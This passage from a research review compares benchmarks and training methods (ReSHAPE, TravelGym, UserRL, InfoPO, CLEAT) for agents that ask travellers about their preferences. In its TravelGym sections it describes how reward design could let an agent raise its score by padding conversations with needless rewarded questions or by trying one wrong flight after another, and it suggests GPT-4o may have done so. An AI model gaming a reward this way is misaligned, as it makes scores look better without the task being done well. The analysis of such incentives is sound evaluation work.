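| Kimi K3, mini-SWE-agent | 25.9 | 31.6 | 14.0 | 44% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 27.5 | 19.3 | 12.0 | 43% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini CLI | 26.3 | 14.4 | 9.3 | 36% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 21.5 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 47% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 15.5 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 11% | 15% |
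| gpt-oss-120b, OpenHands | 6.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 10% | 10% |

(The F1 column averages the F1 of each trip, so it doesn't follow from the average precision and recall.)

Across all 14 systems, acceptance ranged from 10% to 47%, and no system admitted more than 32% of the acceptable plans (recall). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues blame the agents' choice of actions. Three quarters of those actions were asking questions or checking plans without the traveller, while a tenth were showing the traveller a plan. Systems that showed more plans from outside the current specification also had higher recall, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

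The agents look better when judged by the plans their users would get. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had just over a third of the reference's F1, but the traveller accepted its plans for 47% of trips. That is eight points below the reference with one planner and equal to it with the other. With only 88 trips, that gap could be due to chance. Stronger models than those tested existed by the time the paper appeared.

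The results for 87 shopping tasks were similar. The reference trade-off raised acceptance from 26% to 38% with the Gemini planner and from 22% to 57% with GPT-6 Luna. Recall was again the agents' main weakness, at 13% or less. However, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 47% acceptance with the Gemini planner, above the reference's 38%.

### Four ways to spend ten units

The correlation might exist only because stronger models both show more plans and write better specifications, even if showing plans doesn't help. To test this, ReSHAPE gave the same model four different protocols.

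- Ask-before-Plan, named after the dataset, allows only questions about one feature at a time.
- Self-Directed Revision allows no contact with the traveller. The agent checks plans and revises the specification on its own.
- Exception Probing shows the traveller one plan at a time that the current specification excludes.
- Trade-off Probing shows two excluded plans, one with a compensating advantage and one without. Each pair costs two units.

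| Model and protocol | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accepted: Gemini planner | Accepted: GPT-6 Luna planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash: Ask-before-Plan | 14.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash: Self-Directed Revision | 6.9 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash: Exception Probing | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 35% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash: Trade-off Probing | 14.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 26% | 40% |
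| Claude Sonnet 4.6: Ask-before-Plan | 14.1 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: Self-Directed Revision | 10.1 | 30.1 | 5.1 | 19% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: Exception Probing | 17.2 | 40.4 | 13.8 | 39% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: Trade-off Probing | 18.5 | 28.2 | 12.1 | 32% | 32% |

Both models did better by showing plans than by asking or working alone. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, Exception Probing beat asking by 9.7 points of F1 (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 15.0). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lead was 11.2 points.

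But an agent that only shows plans does no better than one that can also ask questions and run its own checks. With all three options, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached an acceptable plan on 31% to 36% of trips, about the same as with Exception Probing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached one on 43% to 47%, compared with 39% under Exception Probing. The evidence favours showing plans over asking narrow questions, but it doesn't support dropping questions altogether.

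Trade-off Probing is the method most like the questioning used in decision analysis, and it depends on guessing the right trade-off. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, it ended with a meaningful trade-off on only 28 of the 88 trips. Its F1 was 20.1 on those trips, close to the reference's 23.7, but 8.6 on the other 60. Some of that difference comes from the 28 trips being easier, since Exception Probing also did better on them.

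### Why higher recall stops helping

The planner needs to find only one acceptable plan. The initial specification admits so few that the planner often finds none, so admitting more helps at first. In Exception Probing, a single judgment from the traveller doubled the acceptance rate. After about four units of feedback, recall kept rising but acceptance did not.

A simplified planner that picks a plan at random shows why. If a specification allows 1,000 plans and 400 are acceptable, the planner succeeds 40% of the time. If it allows 10,000 plans, of which 4,000 are acceptable, recall is ten times higher but the chance of success is still 40%. If only 1,800 of the 9,000 added plans are acceptable, the total is 2,200 acceptable plans and the chance falls to 22%.

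The results from 5,368 specifications show a similar pattern, although the real planner doesn't pick at random. Each cell gives the share of trips for which the planner delivered an acceptable plan.

| Recall | Precision 0–5 | Precision 5–15 | Precision 15–30 | Precision 30–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 5% | 4% | 64% | 58% |
| 10–30 | 46% | 39% | 48% | 81% |
| 30–60 | 22% | 54% | 43% | 77% |
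| 60–100 | 28% | 67% | 66% | 92% |

A specification with high precision can work well even if it leaves out most acceptable plans. The reference specification on the Savannah trip, for example, had a recall of only 6.8. By contrast, Exception Probing with Gemini 3.6 Flash had nearly the same average recall as the reference but about half the precision, and its acceptance rate was 20 points lower.

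F1 combines precision and recall. When the planner succeeded with one specification and failed with another on the same trip, the successful one had the higher F1 in 87% of cases, the higher precision in 85% and the higher recall in 71%. Researchers can therefore use F1 to compare two revisions of one request without running a planner, though precision alone would work almost as well.

### Evidence from real people

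Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested their simulated traveller against the judgments of 20 students. Each student read six descriptions of a traveller and chose between two plans on that traveller's behalf. One plan met the initial request. The other broke a condition but offered either an advantage the traveller valued or a decoy they didn't care about.

| What the plan outside the request offered | Students who chose it | Simulated traveller's choice |
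|---|---|---|
| An advantage the traveller valued | 42 of 60 (70%) | always this plan |
| A decoy | 11 of 60 (18%) | never this plan |

Overall, 76% of the students' choices matched the simulated traveller's. No fixed set of answers could have matched more of their choices, because the students disagreed with one another.

This is good evidence that people accept the planted trade-offs when they know what a traveller values. But the students read those values in a written profile and were not choosing their own trips. Nobody questioned them first to see whether they could describe the trade-off without seeing the plans. The study therefore supports the way the simulated traveller judges plans, but doesn't test whether real travellers reveal more by reacting to plans than by answering questions.

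Other studies with real people give mixed support. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to offer options when a user's wishes are still vague. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model. With about 25 people in each group, that is a difference of one person. The gains were clearer in simulation, including on unfamiliar tasks, ten of which were travel plans. But Kim and colleagues designed simulated users who could not state wishes they had not yet formed, so some questions were bound to fail.

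In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), researchers prompted people to think about how to change a software interface. The prompts drew out 332 requests, many of which people had not expressed before. People had trouble when the interface felt finished or when they couldn't picture an alternative.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), however, reports that open-ended questions gave a language model much better information for predicting people's preferences than comparisons between two options did. A statistical method that used comparisons did better still, so the usefulness of a user's reaction depends partly on how well the agent can interpret it.

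### The questions the agents could not ask

The asking protocol was much more restrictive than ordinary conversation. An agent could ask which direction the traveller preferred on one feature, or whether that feature mattered. It could not ask for an exact limit, describe a concrete plan or mention two features in the same question. The 14 freely acting systems had the same question tool but could also show plans.

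A human travel agent planning the Savannah trip might ask, "Would you mind restaurants with longer menus if dinner cost half as much?" Keeney and Raiffa's method consists of questions like this, but the protocol doesn't allow them. The poor result for asking shows that questions about one feature at a time rarely uncover trade-offs, but travellers might still be able to answer direct questions about them.

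Even the narrow questions could have been more useful to a better agent. The Savannah traveller had a strong preference about meal cost that the request didn't mention. An agent that learned this could look for cheaper restaurants, notice that the cuisine limit excluded them, and try loosening it. *ReSHAPE* can't separate the failure to get this information from the failure to use it, because it didn't test the asking agents with all the single-feature answers provided upfront.

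Showing a plan also gives the agent more direct information about its score than asking a question does. *ReSHAPE* scores a specification by which plans the traveller would accept, and the agent learns the traveller's verdict on each plan it shows. This feedback is useful in real life too, but here the agent learns from the same list of options it is scored on. A rule that fits Savannah's 23 restaurants may be a poor guide to what the traveller would want in another city. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing revisions on unseen options.

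*ReSHAPE* may also favour showing plans because it counts a question and a plan equally toward the agent's limit. A real traveller can answer a short question in seconds but needs longer to read a three-day itinerary. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated users limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more of it than a question does. A question can also prompt those users to change their minds, whereas the *ReSHAPE* traveller's preferences never change. Counting each plan as two questions would probably not reverse the result, though, because an agent could still show five plans, and acceptance had stopped rising after about four.

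*ReSHAPE* builds one trade-off into each trip, always within a single category such as restaurants, so it is less clear what would happen with several. A real traveller might accept a cheaper hotel to pay for a better flight, and also leave early to gain an afternoon in the city. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as trade-offs are added, and ten plans would cover only a few of them. Asking what matters most might then be the better way to choose which plans to show.

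### Facts to ask about and trade-offs to show

*ReSHAPE* gives the agent the traveller's party size, dates and destination from the start. Questions work best for these details because travellers know the answers and can state them briefly. A parent, for example, can say in one word how many children are coming, so an agent has no need to work out the size of the family by showing the parent a series of hotel rooms.

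The right approach depends on what the traveller can already say and on what the agent can find out by searching.

| What is uncertain | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the traveller knows | party size, dates, a food allergy | ask directly |
| A firm preference the traveller knows | refuses to fly | ask directly |
| A compromise that depends on the options | a lower restaurant rating for cheaper meals | search, then show real alternatives |
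| A request that no plan can satisfy | a budget below the cheapest fare | explain the conflict and propose a change |
| A detail that wouldn't change the choice | room type, when one hotel suits every answer | go ahead without asking |

The last two rows follow a distinction that *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested with logic problems about scheduling, apartments and similar choices. GPT-6 Astra made 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 of them on problems where it already had enough information to act.

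Agents can also show options too readily. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of creative tools that use AI, finds that systems often produce something and ask the user to react, even when the user already knows what they want. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite habit in planning agents. *Each to his own* (2011) compared five ways of using an energy-saving recommender and found that different types of users preferred different ones.

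For most trips, it makes sense to ask about facts such as party size before showing plans. If an agent shows a family of four a cheap hotel room with one bed and they reject it without giving a reason, the agent might conclude that they want something more luxurious when they just need more beds. An agent that already knows the party size can learn more about the family's tastes from a rejection. Most of the benefit in *ReSHAPE* came from the first four units of feedback, so an agent with ten turns could ask several factual questions and still have enough turns left to show plans.

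## Training agents to ask on simulated travel tasks

*ACCORD* concluded that a prompt alone does not make agents ask well, and that they will need training. Between September 2025 and October 2026, four groups tried to teach this skill on UserBench's trips. Three trained the model, and the fourth changed only its instructions. All four got higher travel scores, but it is harder to tell whether their agents ask better questions, because the scores mostly measure what the agent books.

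### What TravelGym rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a number, called the reward, for how well each attempt went. The training program then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts.

TravelGym adapts UserBench for this kind of practice. Qian and colleagues released it in September 2025 as one of the eight practice environments, or gyms, in UserRL. It has 925 trips for training and keeps UserBench's 471 for testing. As in UserBench, the traveller gives one preference at a time, as a hint, but the agent earns rewards along the way.

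| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks specifically about a preference the traveller has | 0.2 |
| Asks about anything else, asks vaguely or makes conversation | 0 |
| Searches with the right details | 0.2 |
| Picks the best option | 1.0 |
| Picks a correct but more expensive option | 0.8 |
| Picks a wrong option | 0 |

The rewards for questions and searches matter only in training. For the test score, Qian and colleagues count only the agent's picks.

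An agent loses only a turn for a wrong pick, and the trip continues until it has found every best option or run out of turns. An agent might therefore learn to try one cheap flight after another, as GPT-4o seems to have done when UserBench allowed several choices. This would raise its score without improving its questions.

### When a needless question pays

Suppose a traveller wants one flight and has four preferences about it. After a search, only the layover preference distinguishes between the remaining suitable flights. The table shows the reward for each of four possible conversations.

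| Conversation | Plain total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Search, pick a wrong flight | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Search, ask all four questions, pick a wrong flight | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Search, ask about layovers, pick the best flight | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Search, ask all four questions, pick the best flight | 2.0 | 1.00 |

With the plain total, the three needless questions add 0.6. An agent that asks everything and then books the wrong flight scores 1.0, while an agent that asks nothing and finds the best flight half the time averages 0.7.

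The discounted total, which UserRL also tests, multiplies the reward at turn *j* by 0.8^(*j*−1), so later rewards count for less:

*R* = *r*₁ + 0.8*r*₂ + 0.8²*r*₃ + …

A rewarded question now brings in 0.2 but shrinks everything after it by a fifth. If the rest of the conversation is worth *V*, a question that changes nothing pays only when

0.2 + 0.8*V* > *V*, which means *V* < 1.

When only one pick remains and the agent is certain to choose the best option, *V* is exactly 1 and a needless question doesn't change the total, so the last two rows of the table are equal. With two bookings still to make, *V* is usually above 1 and a needless question lowers the total. But if the expected value of the last pick is only 0.5, a needless question raises the total to 0.6. Qian and colleagues chose the discount to encourage early progress, and it also removes much of the incentive to ask needless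 questions.

### UserRL: sharing the credit between turns

UserRL trains with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same trip eight times, and the training program reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The program also has to assign credit to each turn. Training collapsed when the program used the raw rewards, because so many turns earn zero. Qian and colleagues compared three alternatives, shown here for a made-up conversation.

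| Turn | Raw reward | Equal credit | Reward-to-go | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.2 | same for all | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Question on which the traveller has no preference | 0 | same for all | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Question about layovers | 0.2 | same for all | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Best flight | 1.0 | same for all | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reward-to-go adds discounted later rewards to each turn's own reward, so the fruitless question gets 0.80 only because it came before a good pick. The exponential scheme raises every reward of zero to 0.5, whether or not the turn was useful. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that neither scheme measures what a turn actually contributed.

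| Credit per turn | Score for the whole conversation | Qwen3-4B, travel | Qwen3-8B, travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | discounted | 0.509 | 0.573 |
| Exponential | discounted | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| Reward-to-go | discounted | 0.463 | 0.572 |
| Equal | plain total | 0.446 | 0.505 |

The 4B model scored 0.141 before training and more than three times that afterward. This put it ahead of two much larger models that didn't have this training, Qwen3-32B (0.172) and GPT-4o (0.364).

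Qian and colleagues conclude that the score for the whole conversation matters more than how credit is divided among the turns. That holds on average across the eight gyms but is less clear for travel. With the 8B model, switching from equal to exponential credit lowered travel performance as much as switching from the discounted total to the plain total.

Before the reinforcement learning, the models were trained on about 1,000 of the best conversations in which GPT-4o had played the agent. Without this first step, their progress levelled off early, so part of the gain may come from learning how to use the gyms' interface. Kong and colleagues later ran UserRL without this first step, and Qwen3-4B's travel score still rose from 0.277 to 0.538, though with a different simulated user.

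The trained models also kept earning rewards for longer. Across the eight gyms, Qwen3-4B earned its last reward after an average of 2.3 turns without training and 6.1 with it. In TravelGym a rewarded turn can be a question, a search or a pick, so the increase doesn't show that the agent asked more questions. There is also no sign that training on the plain total led to padding, since the last reward came after 5.4 turns, slightly earlier than the 6.1 under the discounted total.

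A single training run needs about four million replies from the simulated user. To save money, Qian and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the simulated user in training and GPT-4o only in the tests. When they used GPT-4o for both, scores were generally higher, probably because the agent was tested with the same simulated user it had trained with.

### InfoPO: rewarding replies that change the next step

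GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group scores the same. Early in InfoPO's training runs, this happened in 38% of groups for Qwen2.5-7B and 42% for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the gyms. A good question also gets little or no credit if the agent then books the wrong hotel.

InfoPO, from March 2026, adds a reward for each turn that depends on how much the reply affected what the agent did next. The program takes the agent's actual next message and calculates how likely the model was to write it, first with the traveller's reply in view and then with the reply replaced by "No information found." The reward is the average difference in log-probability:

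*r*ₜ = (1/*L*) Σₖ [log π(*y*ₖ | *h*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁) − log π(*y*ₖ | *h*ₜ, ∅, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁)]

Here π is the model, *y*₁ to *y*_L are the word pieces of the next message, *h*ₜ is the conversation so far, *o*ₜ is the reply and ∅ is the placeholder. Suppose the agent picks a direct flight after the traveller mentions a tight schedule. If each word piece has a probability of 0.6 with the reply and 0.2 without it, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the traveller had no preference and the agent would have done the same anyway, the reward is zero.

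Kong and colleagues also prove that an agent can't succeed reliably without a minimum amount of this information. The made-up Chicago request had 42 equally likely combinations of party size, cuisine and budget. To get all three right 90% of the time, an agent must gain at least 3.0 units of information. Certainty would require log 42, or 3.7 units. The proof matches the program only approximately, because the proof averages over possible replies and the program uses a fixed placeholder. A high reward still doesn't guarantee success, because misreading a hint also changes the next step.

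For this reason, InfoPO combines the information reward with the ordinary task reward. After rescaling both within the group, it adds them as

*A* = *A*(task) + *β* × *g* × *A*(information), with *g* = 1 / (1 + e^(*σ*/*T*)),

where *σ* is the spread of task rewards in the group. In the gyms, *β* and *T* are both 0.5. When all attempts score the same, the information part has a weight of 0.25, and when the spread is 0.5 the weight falls to 0.13. Kong and colleagues call this mechanism a gate.

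| Travel score | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.441 | 0.277 |
| Information reward only | 0.485 | 0.352 |
| UserRL | 0.546 | 0.538 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| InfoPO | 0.588 | 0.589 |

The second row is the best evidence in these papers for the effect of better information-seeking alone. Rewarding only informative replies produced roughly a quarter to a third of InfoPO's full gain on travel. The rest came with an added reward for the outcome.

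InfoPO brought both small models to about the score of the untrained Gemini-3-Flash (0.574), slightly below that of the untrained GPT-4o-mini (0.596). The simulated traveller that GPT-4o-mini talked to was also run by GPT-4o-mini.

The results for the eight kinds of trip give a reason to doubt what the score measures.

| Trips | Preferences | Qwen2.5-7B: untrained | Qwen2.5-7B: InfoPO | Qwen3-4B: untrained | Qwen3-4B: InfoPO | Gemini-3-Flash, untrained |
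|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel-22 | 4 | 0.372 | 0.634 | 0.250 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Travel-33 | 6 | 0.457 | 0.598 | 0.257 | 0.589 | 0.572 |
| Travel-44 | 8 | 0.331 | 0.588 | 0.278 | 0.591 | 0.588 |
| Travel-233 | 8 | 0.485 | 0.603 | 0.256 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Travel-333 | 9 | 0.475 | 0.615 | 0.245 | 0.577 | 0.600 |
| Travel-334 | 10 | 0.472 | 0.583 | 0.323 | 0.583 | 0.528 |
| Travel-444 | 12 | 0.447 | 0.595 | 0.216 | 0.616 | 0.568 |
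| Travel-2222 | 8 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.388 | 0.565 | 0.565 |

An agent can't find out every preference on a Travel-444 trip and still make all the bookings within the 16-turn limit. Yet the trained models did about as well on Travel-444 as on Travel-22, which has only four preferences. In UserBench's own tests, scores fell when a booking had more preferences. If the trained models' scores depended mainly on knowing what the traveller wants, they should also have been lower on Travel-444.

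Training helped least on the trips with four bookings, and it didn't help Qwen2.5-7B on them at all. Those trips need exactly 16 turns if the agent makes no mistakes.

The same breakdown can't support comparisons between training methods. For Qwen2.5-7B, UserRL scores exactly 0.008 higher than RAGEN, another baseline, on all eight kinds of trip, and several other rows also differ by constants. Separately measured results would almost never show this pattern.

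Kong and colleagues also checked whether agents could earn the information reward with vague questions that prompt long answers. They compared questions about a specific detail the task needs with generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?"

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions among the 10% most rewarded turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
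| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The gate clearly helps. But the examples of specific questions are about phone numbers, order numbers and reservation codes, which are customer service details, so we can learn little from the check about travel preferences. A specific question can also be unnecessary, such as one about checked bags when every remaining flight includes them.

In the gyms, InfoPO's agents took more turns early in training and then shortened their messages. The information reward gradually became concentrated in the first few turns, which suggests the agents learned to ask early and then act.

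### CLEAT: comparing asking with going ahead

A traveller's reply can change what the agent does without improving the booking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about airlines may reveal more about the traveller, but only a question about arrival time helps the agent choose between the flights.

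CLEAT, from October 2026, therefore measures what a question adds to the final result. For a conversation *h* and a detail *z* that the agent could ask about, the value is

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*),

where *Q* is the expected score if the agent asks about *z* and then continues, and *V* is the expected score if it continues on its own. This resembles the textbook rule for the value of a question, but both terms describe the agent as it currently is. If the agent ignores replies, even a well-chosen question has no value. If it would have asked the same thing a turn later, the question adds little.

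To estimate a question's value, the program pauses a practice conversation and plays it forward five times with the same hidden preferences. Two runs continue without an added question, two begin with the question that a small prediction model, the controller, predicts will be most valuable, and one begins with a different question. A question's value is the average score of the runs that begin with it minus the average score of the runs without an added question. Suppose the two runs without an added question score 0.2 and 1.0, an average of 0.6. If both runs with a question about arrival time score 1.0, that question is worth 0.4. If the run with a question about airlines scores 0.2, that question is worth −0.4.

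One run is weak evidence, so the controller learns from many such comparisons. The agent learns from the same runs, with a correction for the controller's choice of which questions to try. The value of each question changes as the agent's abilities change during training, so the program keeps making new comparisons.

The comparison discourages needless questions because a question gets credit only if asking it leads to a higher score than going ahead without it. After training, the controller asks only when it predicts a gain above zero. Huang and colleagues' formula can also subtract a penalty for each question, but they set the penalty to zero where a benchmark doesn't specify one. TravelGym has no penalty by default, so the only downside of asking on travel tasks is that each question uses a turn.

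CLEAT may still reward questions whose answers are useless, because it takes its training score from TravelGym's own rewards. If the program adds those rewards up, a question about a real preference earns 0.2 even when the answer doesn't help, and the controller will learn to count that as a gain.

All the results below are for Qwen3-4B and average three training runs or repeats.

| Method | Travel score |
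|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 |
| InfoPO | 35.4 |
| GRPO | 42.3 |
| Untrained, asking when it predicts a large enough gain | 49.2 |
| Learning from demonstrations | 50.5 |
| CLEAT, without the controller after training | 59.5 |
| CLEAT | 63.7 |

Most of the gain is in the trained agent itself, because switching off the controller costs only about four points. (The agent still chooses from a prepared list of details, and a fixed program still words the questions.)

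The fourth row shows a method in which an untrained model estimates its chance of success if it asks and if it acts, then asks when the difference passes a threshold that the researchers tuned on separate examples. This nearly doubled the score and beat ordinary GRPO. A numerical threshold may work better than a general instruction to notice uncertainty, such as the one in *ACCORD*'s prompt.

The travel score is generous, though, because Huang and colleagues use the highest reward the agent earns at any single step. One correct hotel is enough for a high score, even if the agent books the wrong flight. A valid search alone earns 20 points out of 100. If every conversation contains at least one valid search or rewarded question, CLEAT's 63.7 means the agent got at least one booking right on 55% to 73% of trips, compared with 8% to 11% before training. That is a large improvement, but getting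 one booking right is far from getting the whole trip right, and the score doesn't measure elicitation separately.

InfoPO's travel scores may come from the same rule. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.277 in InfoPO and 0.267 here, but 0.141 in UserRL. A shared rule would also help explain why GPT-4o-mini scored six times as high in InfoPO as in UserRL. Kong and colleagues, however, describe InfoPO's travel score as the success rate of the final decision.

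InfoPO scored 35.4 in Huang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 58.9 in its own paper, and did worse than plain GRPO. Huang and colleagues used a different simulated traveller (Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of GPT-4o-mini) and a different implementation. Whatever the cause, the one independent comparison here did not reproduce InfoPO's advantage on travel.

### Communication Policy Evolution: rewriting the instructions

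The method Ma and colleagues published in June 2026 improves the model's written instructions on how to communicate, without changing the model itself. It uses four types of traveller, and the agent has access to each traveller's type.

- One answers only simple questions.
- One answers only multiple-choice questions.
- One refuses messages that contain more than one question.
- One wants the agent to ask at least three questions.

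Each reply also carries a penalty: 1 for repeating the basic facts of the trip, 2 for revealing a preference, and 3 for a refusal or "I don't know". An unanswerable question therefore incurs a larger penalty than one that brings out a preference.

In each round, the agent works through a batch of trips. The same model then reads the conversations, the scores and the travellers' full requirements, and proposes an addition to the instructions. The program keeps the addition for the next round only if it raises the score on that batch. The expanded instructions become the new best version only if they also beat the previous best on a separate set of trips.

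Only success on the task determines which instructions are kept, not how much the agents communicate. A needless question therefore counts against the instructions only if it uses up a turn or annoys a traveller into refusing, although the model that rewrites the instructions is told to avoid "over-proactive suggestions". Ma and colleagues do report how much the agents communicate, so readers can see whether the agents improved by communicating more.

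| Agent and instructions | Travel score (maximum 2.4) | Thrift (higher is cheaper) | Conversations that suited the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, text only | 1.437 | 0.045 | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, text and forms | 1.233 | 0.145 | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, text and forms, rewritten | 1.533 | 0.170 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, text only | 1.013 | 0.345 | 85.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, text and forms | 0.906 | 0.195 | 76.6% |
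| GPT-5-mini, text and forms, rewritten | 1.113 | 0.205 | 84.5% |

(Ma and colleagues call the third column "proactivity", and it rises as the cost of the conversation falls. The last column covers successful trips only.)

With the rewritten instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than with text alone and communicated with less effort, which suggests it asked better questions. GPT-5-mini also did better, but its communication took more effort. Ma and colleagues tried the method only where offering both text and forms had made results worse, so there was an obvious fault to correct.

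The type of traveller affected scores more than the rewriting did. Using text alone, GPT-5-mini scored 1.328 with travellers who wanted more questions, 0.988 with those who refused combined questions, 0.948 with those who needed simple ones and 0.788 with those who wanted multiple choice. Asking at least three questions may have helped, but the travellers who wanted more questions also had no rule that made them refuse to answer, so the agent could learn more from each question.

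### What carries over to other tasks and other users

TravelGym takes both its training and test trips from UserBench's material, which has 24 categories of preference. An agent could therefore learn these categories as a checklist, as the tuned models in Ask-before-Plan may have done with eleven kinds of gap. It would know to ask about layovers and parking without getting better at noticing what a new request leaves out.

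IntentionGym offers a partial test. A user makes a vague request, about travel or something else, and the agent earns credit for each missing detail its questions cover. The gym measures elicitation directly, and none of the three training methods used it. TelepathyGym, also new to the agents, is a guessing game in which they ask yes-or-no questions.

| Method and model | IntentionGym: before | IntentionGym: after | TelepathyGym: before | TelepathyGym: after |
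|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL, Qwen3-4B | 1.740 | 1.808 | 0.488 | 0.610 |
| InfoPO, Qwen3-4B | 1.660 | 1.862 | 0.488 | 0.542 |
| CLEAT, Qwen3-4B | 1.855 | 2.092 | 0.491 | 0.577 |
| InfoPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.254 | 1.892 | 0.292 | 0.488 |

The skill partly carries over, but Qwen3-4B gained only 4% to 13% on IntentionGym, while its travel scores at least doubled. Three of the four UserRL versions of this model did worse on IntentionGym than the untrained model; the table shows the one that improved. Much of the improvement on travel therefore probably comes from things specific to TravelGym, such as searching correctly, knowing the categories and submitting more answers. Qwen2.5-7B gained far more on IntentionGym, but it started much lower.

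CLEAT also reports results on IN3, a set of general requests, some vague and some complete. An agent gets credit for asking about the vague requests and going ahead with the complete ones, so asking every time doesn't help. CLEAT's trained model was right on 84.0% of the requests, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model and 77.5% for a model trained on demonstrations. On the vague requests, it recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. The IN3 results are better evidence of good judgement about when to ask than any of the travel scores.

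UserRL's agents were trained with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user and still did well when GPT-4o took that role. Kong and colleagues tested their trained Qwen2.5-7B with three versions of the simulated user.

| Simulated user in the test | Average score over the eight gyms |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, as in training | 0.552 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to answer more clearly | 0.563 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.558 |

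The scores barely change, although the travel score could have changed more than the average over eight gyms. Huang and colleagues used the same model to simulate the user in training and in the tests, so CLEAT's results don't show whether its gains would hold with a different user.

These swaps replace the language model that simulates the traveller but keep most of the rules it follows. An agent trained under those rules has never been trained with a traveller who answers three questions at once, or who says they have no preference and later turns out to have one.

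## How far simulated travellers resemble real ones

An agent's score for asking depends partly on how the simulated traveller answers. Suppose a traveller has six hidden preferences and the agent always asks the same two specific questions. If each answer reveals one preference, the agent learns two of the six. If each answer reveals two, it learns four, and if the traveller then volunteers the rest, it learns all six.

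### What the traveller reveals, and when

Benchmarks differ widely in how they reveal a user's requirements. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) introduces VagueBench, which covers many kinds of vague request and has a simulated user who never volunteers anything. Three travel benchmarks instead reveal requirements whether or not the agent asks. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) adds them at fixed turns and gives the agent nobody to question. The simulated travellers in *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) and *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) answer questions but also bring up requirements themselves.

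| Benchmark | What the user volunteers | How the user answers | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VagueBench | nothing | with the one detail the question exactly matches | – |
| *ACCORD* | nothing | plainly if asked directly, but deflects questions about wishes not yet formed | the user relaxes a wish when the agent reports a problem |
| UserBench | a hint, after three turns without a useful question | with one hint per message | nothing |
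| GroupTravelBench | objections to proposals that cross a strong wish | only the question asked | up to two compromises per traveller |
| COMPASS | every requirement, on a script | from the script only | the user adds requirements |
| TRIP-Bench | up to four instructions per turn | at once, or with "I don't know" | the user adds, changes, cancels and restores requirements |
| Flex-TravelPlanner | one constraint per later turn | not at all | new constraints arrive |

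The VagueBench user gives only one matching detail per question, even if others are also close matches. This strict rule lets researchers credit each preference to the question that brought it out, but it undervalues broad questions that would work on real people. Someone asked about requirements for a meal might mention an allergy, a price and a dislike of noise in one answer. A more generous rule would overvalue lazy questions by giving them as much credit as good ones.

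The benchmarks also have different rules for repeated questions. The TRIP-Bench traveller shows impatience and refuses to reply if the agent asks something the traveller answered within the last three rounds. The VagueBench user says "I mentioned that earlier" or repeats the answer, and the agent earns no new credit. An agent that forgets an answer can therefore get it again from some simulated users but not others. Most real customers would probably repeat themselves once or twice before giving up.

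Travellers who change their minds do so for different reasons. The *ACCORD* traveller responds to what the agent reports, while the TRIP-Bench traveller mostly changes requirements when the program schedules it, and has instructions to stand firm if the agent tries to talk them out of something. (One group of tasks starts with impossible requirements, and there the traveller may withdraw one after the agent reports the problem.)

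### Three tests of adapting to new requirements

Oh and colleagues took 120 TravelPlanner requests and gave the model the constraints in one, two or three turns. The model also received all the flight, hotel and restaurant records it needed. The table shows how often its final plan stayed within budget in the one-turn and two-turn versions.

| When the model learned the budget | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
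|---|---|---|
| With all the other constraints | 52% | 44% |
| In the first turn, before one more constraint | 47% | 45% |
| In the second turn, after the others | 63% | 67% |

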